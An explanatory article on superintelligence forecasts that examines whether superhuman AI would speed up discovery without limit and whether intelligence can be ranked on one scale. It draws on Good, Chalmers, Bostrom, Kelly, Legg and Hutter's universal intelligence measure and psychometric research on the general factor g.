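# Would superhuman intelligence bring unlimited technological discovery, and is intelligence a single quantity?

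## The two claims and the terms of the dispute

Superintelligence is a hypothetical mind, usually artificial, that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and they disagree widely about what it would do to technology. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin said that sensible people differ greatly even on the peak effect of AI that matches humans across the board. Some expect it to add 0.3 percentage points to annual economic growth, he said, while others expect growth of 1,000% a year or more.

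Forecasts near the top of that range usually rest on two claims. The single-scale assumption is that one number for intelligence can rank all minds, at least roughly, with a mouse below a person and some future machine above every person. The discovery claim is that a system high enough in that ranking could invent almost anything quickly.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call the single-scale assumption the linear model. They point out that "linear" describes the ranking, not the speed of progress. A forecast that intelligence will rise exponentially still assumes that it can be measured on a single scale.

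### Good's argument and Bostrom's definition

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, on the condition, which many later retellings omit, that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

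Good concludes that if a machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, people no longer need to do the inventing. By itself, this does not imply anything about how much the machine would invent, or how soon.

The explosion needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made explicit in *The Singularity* when he reconstructed Good's argument. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail through diminishing returns. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after. If gains keep halving like this, even an endless line of successors ends up only about 21% above the starting point.

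Good's "ultraintelligent machine" is now usually called a "superintelligence", and the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard definition. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, defines it as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An earlier version, in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), excludes the chess computer Deep Blue because it is good at only one thing. It also excludes the scientific community, which achieves things no single person could, but is too loosely integrated to be an intellect and does worse than individuals in many fields (for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it).

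Both of Bostrom's definitions compare a system with people domain by domain, so neither requires a single scale. They also leave the discovery claim open. Bostrom (2009) supports that claim with a premise about history in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with his later book. He suggested that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If it is, a mind much better at inventing should speed up invention enormously, and he concluded that all sorts of theoretically possible technologies would come quickly. Most of the dispute over discovery is about that premise.

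### Three strengths of the discovery claim

People who say that AI will speed up "technology" may mean any of three stages. Discovery is finding out something true about the world. Invention is making a device or method that works for the first time. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working version to wide use. These stages were separate for penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, a team at Oxford turned the substance into a usable drug around 1940, and ordinary patients got it only once factories could produce it in bulk. A very clever machine might shorten one stage without changing the others much.

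The strong version of the discovery claim is that a superintelligence could produce any physically possible invention within a few years. Bostrom comes closest to holding it. In an interview with Vikas Shah, he said that the whole range of physically possible technologies could be "realized in short order", so that developments which once seemed millennia away would arrive soon after machine intelligence did, though "short order" doesn't specify a number of years. The list in his 2003 paper, which gives an idea of the scope, includes self-reproducing interstellar probes, the elimination of ageing and disease, and the revival of people in cryonic storage.

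The middle version is that decades of progress would fit into a few years. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive "a century in a decade", a tenfold speed-up. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar forecast for biology. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra goes much further and thinks there is a good chance of 10,000 years' worth of progress by 2050.

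On the weak version, research speeds up but diffusion continues at its usual pace. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a view like this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described AI enthusiasts who think similarly. They expect that spreading AI and capturing its benefits will take 50 or 100 years by default, and they want to shorten that to 35 by cutting red tape.

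Evidence against the strong version may not count against the other two, so it matters which version is under discussion. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, makes a related distinction between two steps in the dramatic forecast. In the first, automating AI research very quickly makes AI systems far better than human experts, which Epoch finds quite plausible. In the second, a large supply of such systems builds science-fiction technology within a couple of years. That would follow if a shortage of brilliant workers were the main bottleneck, meaning a necessary step that does not speed up when other steps do. Epoch is much less sure that this shortage is the main bottleneck.

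### Kelly's five objections

The best-known statement of the opposing view is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay that the technology writer Kevin Kelly published in the magazine Backchannel in April 2017 and on his site, The Technium. He makes five objections.

1. **Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.** Kelly invites the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a gorilla and a blue whale. Zoologists have no such order. They have many measures for many kinds of thinking, and on some of them animals beat people: a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns.
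2. **Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs.** Human thinking evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. Every design trades one strength against another, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.
3. **Cost will constrain attempts to copy human thinking in other materials.** In theory any computer can run any computation, but the theory assumes unlimited memory and time. In practice the material affects what a machine can do fast enough to be useful. Kelly thinks that very humanlike thought would need something very like living brain tissue, at which point it is cheaper to have a child.
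4. **No dimension of intelligence is infinite.** Other physical quantities have limits. Kelly sees no evidence that the limit of intelligence lies far above the human level.
5. **Intelligence is only one factor in progress.** Kelly's word for the opposite belief is "thinkism". Nobody can work out how cells age by reading the existing literature and reflecting on it, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take calendar time, and particle physicists need a collider however clever they are.

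Kelly's points about dimensions and general-purpose minds count against the single-scale assumption, and his point about thinkism counts against the discovery claim. The cost of imitating a human brain is irrelevant to both, since a machine could outperform people without resembling them. Kelly wrote in 2017, and his examples of machine superiority were calculators and search engines, so his confidence that no AI will be general-purpose needs checking against later systems.

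He has no doubt that a very capable AI would accelerate science, in part because it would ask questions no human would ask. But he denies that results would come in the first minute, day or year. He therefore rejects the strong version of the discovery claim, though his view is compatible with the weak version and perhaps with the middle one.

### How the two claims come apart

Soon afterwards, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a reply to Kelly, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. It grants that intelligence may have many dimensions but argues that "smarter than humans" still has meaning. It compares intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which also takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the job than the blogger who wrote the reply, because each is far better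 at all of those skills.

This relation is dominance, in which one system is at least as good as another at every task and better at some. Suppose that system A scores 9 on mathematics and 2 on planning, while system B scores 6 on both. A ranks higher overall if mathematics gets more than four-sevenths of the weight, and B ranks higher if it gets less. Now add system C, which scores 9 on mathematics and 7 on planning. C dominates both A and B, so no choice of weights can rank either above it. A machine could likewise be better than humanity at every task even if intelligence is not a single quantity.

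Dominance does require a list of tasks, though, and a reader's comment under the CITP post raises this problem. The component skills of a centre fielder are well known, but it is much less clear that anyone has the full list for intelligence. A single exception is also enough to rule out strict dominance, so people do not dominate squirrels if the list includes remembering thousands of acorns. Bostrom's definition avoids this by requiring superiority in "virtually all" domains "of interest", but somebody must then decide which domains are of interest.

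A further difficulty is that scales carry different amounts of information. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race, for example, don't show whether the winner led by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning. The step from 10°C to 20°C is the same size as the step from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on that scale is set at the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, has a true zero, so multiples have meaning too. Four metres is twice two metres, and the ratio is the same in feet.

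Claims about superintelligence often require a more informative scale of intelligence than anyone has shown to exist. "Smarter than any human" requires only a ranking. Chalmers describes superintelligence as a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse, which compares two gaps and so requires an interval scale. "A hundred times as intelligent" requires a ratio scale, as does any statement that AI is improving exponentially. Kelly also assumes a ratio scale, for the sake of argument, when he says that physicists "1,000 times smarter" would learn nothing new without a collider. Chalmers admits that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Scores of 1, 2, 4 and 8 look like explosive growth, but their base-2 logarithms, 0, 1, 2 and 3, look like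 steady progress and rank the systems in the same order. Chalmers responds by accepting only measures that fit ordinary intuitions about intelligence reasonably well, so his argument depends heavily on intuition.

He also shows that the argument can work without the concept of intelligence. It requires a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, since better programmers can build systems that program better still. It also requires a link between that capacity and something people care about, such as the ability to do science. He says that whether this link holds is a substantive question for each capacity. The discovery claim could therefore be true even if the single-scale assumption is false.

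Conversely, a valid single scale of intelligence would not prove that superhuman intelligence would bring unlimited technological discovery. Greater intelligence could lead to more discoveries and still face limits. Even the most intelligent machines might have to wait for cell cultures to grow.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Conceptual argument can show what each claim presupposes and whether the claims are coherent, but not what kinds of mind engineers will actually build. Tests of people and animals can show whether different abilities rise and fall together within a species, a pattern that psychologists summarise with a general factor. They cannot show that the same abilities go together in machines, and Chalmers warns against assuming it. Statistics on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) measure machines directly, but they cover only existing models and the tasks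 that someone thought to include. Experiments are more decisive in one respect, because a single reliable failure at something people do easily refutes strict dominance for that system, though its successor may not share the failure.

For the discovery claim, results in mathematics, computation and physics can establish that some things are impossible for any mind, but they reveal little about how much remains to be discovered within those limits. AI discoveries to date show what present systems can contribute and how much human help they needed, but they are a small sample from systems short of superintelligence. The history of technology shows how fast invention and diffusion have been when people did the research, but it is disputed whether those speeds would carry over to superhuman AI. Economic models work out what follows from assumptions about bottlenecks and returns to research, but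 the assumptions have to come from elsewhere. Surveys record what informed people expect, but informed people can be badly wrong. For example, Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes in *Technological Singularity*.

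## Conceptual arguments over ranking minds on one scale

The most carefully worked-out attempt to measure intelligence as one number is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that takes actions, such as a person, an animal or a program. They express each part of this definition mathematically. The measure doesn't refer to humans, so in principle it applies to any mind.

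### How universal intelligence works

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will come up heads, winning the coins if the guess is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Almost any game, exam or job fits this format, because the designer of the environment decides what earns a reward.

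The universal intelligence of an agent π is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program can describe. V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so no environment counts for more just because it gives larger rewards or lasts longer.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string almost always has high complexity because no short program produces it.

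The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, and each extra bit of complexity halves it. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits, about one in a million.

Some environments must have more weight than others, because there are infinitely many and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the data is preferable. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 is a wrong answer on an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, so giving those environments most of the weight rewards it for using Occam's razor.

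The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A complex environment can be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

The formula gives some sensible rankings. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does the chess computer Deep Blue, because it fails in nearly every environment except chess, which is a fairly complex one. A very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would outrank Deep Blue. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward given the weights, scores highest.

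Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. But the formula still assigns every mind a number, which is all the single-scale assumption requires.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so K is relative to a "reference machine", a computer capable of running any program. Any such machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, so changing machines alters K by no more than a constant number of bits. Legg and Hutter thought this meant the choice of machine hardly mattered, but K is an exponent in the formula. If a change of machine adds 20 bits to the K of one environment and none to that of another, their relative weight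 changes by a factor of about a million.

Hutter himself later helped to show how serious this is. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe an environment in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward forever. They choose the weights so that this environment has 99.9% of the total. Any agent that happens to pick the right first action then scores above 0.999, and any agent that picks the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever else either can do.

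They can use the same method to put AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, close to the bottom. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some choice of reference machine puts it as close to the top as one likes. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

These machines are contrived, and the proofs do not show that two natural choices of machine would disagree about whether a person is more intelligent than a mouse. The obvious fix is to allow only natural machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter discuss one serious attempt from 2010 that failed because its equations had no solution. They also consider allowing only machines that short programs can translate to and from a standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Universal intelligence therefore produces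 a single number only after someone chooses a machine, and the theory does not justify that choice.

Others object to the principle behind the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) agrees with linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but it rejects Occam's razor as the basis for a definition of intelligence.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

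The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, often come up in this dispute. Roughly, the theorems show that all methods of learning or searching perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem weighted equally.

Suppose, for example, that an environment produces three binary digits, and a predictor sees the first two and has to guess the third. If all eight possible sequences are equally likely, then 0 and 1 follow each opening pair equally often, so every rule for guessing, whether "continue the pattern" or "break the pattern", is right half the time.

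The theorems therefore show that no method is better than another without some assumption about which problems will turn up. Universal intelligence is consistent with this because it weights problems unequally, but its ranking depends on those weights.

The theorems concern performance averaged over all logically possible problems, most of which nobody will ever face. Real problems are not an even sample of these, because the physical world has regularities. A system that learned those regularities better than people do could outperform people at every task they care about. The theorems therefore do not rule out a machine superior to people at everything, or establish Kelly's claim that a mind able to do everything must do each thing worse than a specialist.

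### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against linear models

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence almost as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But they deny that anyone can reduce this capacity to one number without arbitrary choices.

They first object to using human intelligence as the standard. People once regarded chess as a peak of human intellect, then decided it was insufficient once machines mastered it. The standard also favours what humans happen to be good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. People learn languages easily but have a very small working memory and struggle with abstract logic.

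Informed people also apply the standard differently to the same machines. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in Nature in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that present systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Many other researchers disagree.

But a poor reference point alone does not show that there is no scale. Zero on the Celsius scale is also a convention, and temperature is still a single quantity.

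The objection about weights is more serious. Suppose someone lists every type of cognitive task, gives each a weight, measures a system on all of them and combines the results. The formula could include a heavy penalty for incompetence at something important. This formula, "Model X", might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Leike and Hutter's proofs concern a mathematical version of the same problem, but they rely on deliberately strange weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that different sets of reasonable weights would also give conflicting results.

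How much formulas for ranking minds would disagree depends on how strongly different abilities correlate. If systems that are good at one task are nearly always good at the others, most plausible formulas will put them in nearly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that correlations between abilities are weak. Conceptual argument cannot establish how weak those correlations are, so psychological tests and factor analyses of AI models matter here.

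The weights would matter less if a single real capacity produced all the scores. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agree because both respond to one physical quantity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single capacity underlies intelligence in this way. For example, seeing the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no clear reason to think it belongs to the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of intelligence would exclude a large part of human cognition.

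IQ tests do not solve the problem, in their view. Puzzle-solving may go along with wider abilities in people, but that link may not hold for other kinds of minds. Language models can score above the human average on such tests without necessarily having the other abilities of a person with the same score.

A score can be useful even if no single capacity produces it. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, distinguish "realism", the assumption that a hidden property called intelligence explains performance, from "generality", which they define as expected performance across a range of tasks. They recommend dropping realism and keeping generality. Similarly, a decathlon score is a useful way to rank athletes, and using it doesn't require believing that a single ability explains their results in both the javelin and the 1,500 metres.

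However, expected performance depends on how likely each task is, so a measure of generality must also weight tasks by their likelihood. Dhar and colleagues also warn that, of two systems with the same average score, one might fail only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. So they want evaluators to report how success declines as tasks become more difficult, which takes more than one number.

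The lack of a unified capacity is therefore mainly a reason not to treat intelligence as a cause, but that still matters for forecasts. Bostrom's 2014 book includes an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Such an equation requires intelligence to be measured on at least an interval scale. In a 2015 review, *Ethical Guidelines for a Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for treating intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a one-dimensional value. Davis accepted that this might be a simplification, but he argued that important conclusions depend on it, including that intelligence would pass quickly from human to superhuman.

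### Savant systems

The philosopher Susan Schneider makes a different criticism of the linear picture of AI progress. In "The Global Brain Argument", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, she describes "savant systems", which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well below them at others. She includes present chatbots, which are too broad to count as narrow AI like a chess program but lack some abilities that ordinary adults have.

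Schneider concludes that AI need not become humanlike on its way to superintelligence. Making a chatbot match a normal person in every ability would mean removing some of its abilities as well as adding others. People who expect a humanlike machine as a warning sign might therefore not notice that something more powerful is coming.

This conclusion is compatible with a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that every hiker who reaches a summit must pass the three-quarter mark, but hikers can take different paths. Similarly, a machine could pass through an overall human level with a very unhumanlike mix of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

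They also think savant systems are much more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines and brains work differently. This prediction about engineering does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions alone.

### What dominance can rescue

An example with three systems and three tasks shows which comparisons depend on weights and which do not.

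| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 20 | 68.3 | 78.5 |
| B | 70 | 65 | 75 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| C | 96 | 92 | 80 | 89.3 | 91.6 |

With equal weights, B is slightly ahead of A. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A is well ahead of B. A moves ahead when the third task's share of the total weight falls below 31.25%. Equal weights give it 33.3%, so a small change of opinion about its importance can reverse the ranking. The question "Is A more intelligent than B?" has no answer unless there is an independent reason to prefer one set of weights.

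System C dominates both, so it comes first under any positive weights.

C would also stay first if the examiners scored the tests differently but kept the order of the systems within each test, because dominance depends only on that order. An average, by contrast, assumes that a point on one test is worth as much as a point on another. Suppose the examiners regrade the third test so that A's 20 becomes a 50, while the other two scores stay the same. The order on that test has not changed, but A's equal-weight average rises to 78.3 and overtakes B's.

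The 2017 reply to Kelly on the CITP blog, which used the example of centre fielders, depends on cases like C. CITP adds that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's objections were correct, since a machine would only have to outperform people, not think like them or improve without limit. On this view, machines would overtake people gradually, one ability at a time, and there might be no single moment when they became more intelligent.

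The reply succeeds against Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless, but it works only for a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that over all computable environments, no agent dominates any other. If two agents behave differently, at some point they will choose different actions. One can then describe an environment that leads up to that point and afterwards gives full reward forever for the weaker agent's choice and none for the other's, so the weaker agent does better there. The proof also works for much smaller and simpler classes of environment. Still, hardly anyone would count an environment built to reward one particular mistake as a test of intelligence, and Bostrom's restriction to domains "of interest" would exclude it.

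A less artificial exception may not matter much. Suppose the table had a fourth task, on which C scored 30 and B scored 40. C would no longer dominate B. But if the other three tasks shared the remaining weight equally, B would score higher overall only if the fourth task had more than about two-thirds of the total weight. So a machine with a few weaknesses could be more intelligent than people on nearly any weighting that people would accept, even though it didn't strictly dominate them.

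Dominance also doesn't measure how far apart A and C are. C leads A by 21.0 points under equal weights and by 13.1 under the other weights. Everyone can agree that C is ahead without agreeing on how far, so the CITP reply doesn't support claims that need an interval or ratio scale.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Two prominent AI researchers argued in December 2025 over whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

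LeCun argues that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. People think their own intelligence is general, which he calls an illusion. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory and speed to search through many possible moves. Conversely, he said, robots still cannot do what any cat can.

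Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted, based on the no-free-lunch theorem, that any practical, finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from, but he said brains are still extremely general. In his view, a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and human brains and current AI models approximate such a system. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent the game at all, along with science and the 747.

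Much of this disagreement is about what "general" means. LeCun shows that people fall far short of the best possible performance at some tasks, and Hassabis does not deny this. What Hassabis shows is that people can learn a very wide range of things, which could be true even if they learn many of them slowly and badly.

His appeal to what a system could learn in theory is also of little use for ranking minds. With unlimited memory and time, an old home computer could run any program, so by this standard it equals the fastest supercomputer. Differences in intelligence appear only when time, memory and data are limited, and under those limits specialisation matters.

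LeCun can reject general intelligence and still accept the possibility of superhuman machines. He co-authored *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which calls artificial general intelligence a flawed concept and proposes aiming instead for a system that can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and can also fill in gaps where humans are incapable. Such a system would meet most of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence without requiring a single scale of intelligence.

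## What tests of humans and animals show about general intelligence

The choice of weights matters less when different abilities are correlated. In more than a century of research, psychologists have very consistently found that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better than average on others, even when the tests have little in common. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better at rotating shapes in their minds. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

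In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a study of small groups of schoolchildren. At one preparatory school he had exam results for 33 boys in classics, French, English and mathematics. He also tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear, and obtained a ranking of musical talent for those who took music lessons. All of these measures correlated positively with one another.

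### From a table of correlations to a general factor

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship. These are Spearman's figures for four of his measures. The last row comes from factor analysis.

| | Classics | French | English | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
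| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.51 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | – |
| Loading on one factor | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.65 |

Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of unobserved variables that could reproduce such a table. Suppose one hidden variable affects all four marks, and every other influence affects only one of them. The correlation between any two subjects must then equal the product of their "loadings", which are their correlations with the hidden variable. For classics and French, 0.98 × 0.85 gives 0.83, as observed. The worst match is French and music, where the product is 0.55 and the observed figure is 0.57. Four loadings therefore reproduce six correlations almost exactly, which would not be possible for every table.

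The hidden variable is the general factor, or g. The square of a subject's loading is the share of the variation in that subject that goes with g. This share is 96% for classics and 42% for music, and it averages 68% over the four subjects.

Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities all draw on a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He added that the idea needed far more evidence before anyone accepted it even as a general principle. His samples were too small to support firm conclusions. For 24 village children, he estimated a correlation of 1.01 between general intelligence and general sensory discrimination after correcting for measurement error, but a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

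The general factor describes differences between people, not the contents of any one mind. Tests of a thousand identical clones would show no general factor, however clever the clones were, because their abilities would not differ and there would be nothing to correlate.

### How much the general factor covers

Later studies confirmed the positive manifold in much larger samples. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that the general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in modern intelligence tests.

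In two studies, different sets of tests mostly produced nearly the same general factor. In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues studied 436 adults who had taken 42 tests from three separately developed batteries. The general factors extracted from the three batteries correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00, although no task appeared in more than one battery. A follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), used five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. The correlations were at least 0.95, except for those involving one battery of four similar puzzle tests, where the lowest was 0.77.

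Some of this stability follows from arithmetic. Johnson and colleagues cite a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. It implies that if many tests all correlate positively, two weighted totals of their scores will correlate almost perfectly, whatever positive weights each total uses. Totals from separate sets of tests also correlate strongly. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, the totals from two separate sets of 20 tests will correlate at 0.93.

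This largely answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection about weights for humans. Two reasonable formulas for human intelligence will rank most people in nearly the same order, though they may rank two people differently if those people have similar totals but very different strengths.

A single number also leaves out a lot. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 data sets in 1993 and arranged human abilities in three layers, with the general factor at the top. The second layer contains broad abilities such as verbal comprehension, visuospatial processing and quantitative reasoning. Bryan (2020) notes that researchers now identify more than 17 of these. Each broad ability divides into narrow, measurable skills, which form the third layer. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the general factor accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability, and they warn against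 treating the rest as noise, because different test batteries measure it consistently.

### Four explanations for the same correlations

The obvious explanation of g is that some property of the brain affects performance on every test. Spearman suggested "mental energy", and later candidates include processing speed, working memory and brain size. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accept that several of these play a major part in intelligence but point out that researchers have not agreed on any of them as the single cause.

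As an alternative, Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the mind has many independent elementary processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 100 equally important processes and each test uses a random 50. Any two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though nothing in the mind corresponds to general ability.

The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised several objections to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should draw on few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related, yet they correlate only modestly. Brain damage can destroy one specific ability, whereas the theory seems to predict general impairment. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), Van der Maas and a different group of co-authors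 doubted that the facts behind these objections are all robust.

Van der Maas's own explanation is mutualism, in which abilities help each other to grow. The 2006 paper compares the mind to a lake. Biologists might find that lakes with clean water also have more fish and more plant species, but they would not need a hidden "lake factor" to explain it, since each of these conditions can support the others. In children, a better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. The model borrows an equation from ecology:

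dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, and aᵢ is its growth rate. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without help from the others, which depends on genes and environment. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum covers all the other abilities.

If there are only two abilities and each helps the other by the same amount c, growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁. Here x₁ and x₂ are the finished abilities, and K₁ and K₂ are the limits they would reach without each other's help. If these limits are uncorrelated across children and vary equally, the finished abilities will still correlate at about 0.55 when c is 0.3. This correlation appears during development and has no single source.

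*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) provides some evidence that this happens. The study followed 227 children aged six to eight and found that vocabulary and reasoning each supported growth in the other. However, it covered only one pair of abilities, and the link between them does not rule out a common cause as well.

Process overlap theory (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) modifies Thomson's idea. It holds that tests of every kind draw on a set of general executive processes, such as those that control attention, and on processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material. The shared executive processes make scores on all tests correlate, and the specific ones make verbal tests correlate especially well with each other. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore treat IQ as an index that summarises many abilities without causing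 them, just as a stock market index summarises share prices.

Correlations alone cannot settle which explanation is right. If every ability in the mutualism model strengthens every other equally, each pair ends up with the same positive correlation. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a single common cause affecting all tests equally would produce exactly the same table of correlations, so no amount of this kind of data could distinguish the two models. Kovacs and Conway simulated test scores without assuming any single general ability, and a standard model with g at the top still fitted them.

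In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which also looks for a general factor in AI models, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute distinguishes "psychometric g" from "psychological g". Psychometric g is the statistical regularity that human abilities are correlated, which few researchers dispute. Psychological g is a single capacity that causes those correlations, and whether it exists is still an open question. If one capacity produces all human abilities, a machine with much more of it might be better at everything. But if the correlations come from how human abilities overlap or develop together, a machine built differently could have any mixture of strengths.

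### Whether the factor weakens at high ability

Spearman noticed in 1927 that g seemed to matter less among more able children. Scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.78 among 22 children with intellectual disabilities, but only 0.47 among 78 ordinary children. He compared this to diminishing returns in economics.

Detterman and Daniel (1989) revived the idea with data from the Wechsler intelligence tests. The average correlation between subtests fell from about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78 to about 0.4 among those above 122. However, splitting people into groups by score is crude because it restricts the range within each group. Questions that are too easy for the highest scorers can also weaken correlations at the top. *Differentiation of Cognitive Abilities Across the Life Span* (Tucker-Drob, 2009) avoided splitting the sample by letting the strength of g vary continuously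 with ability. In that model, g accounted for about 75% of the variation in broad abilities among adults of very low ability and about 30% among those of very high ability.

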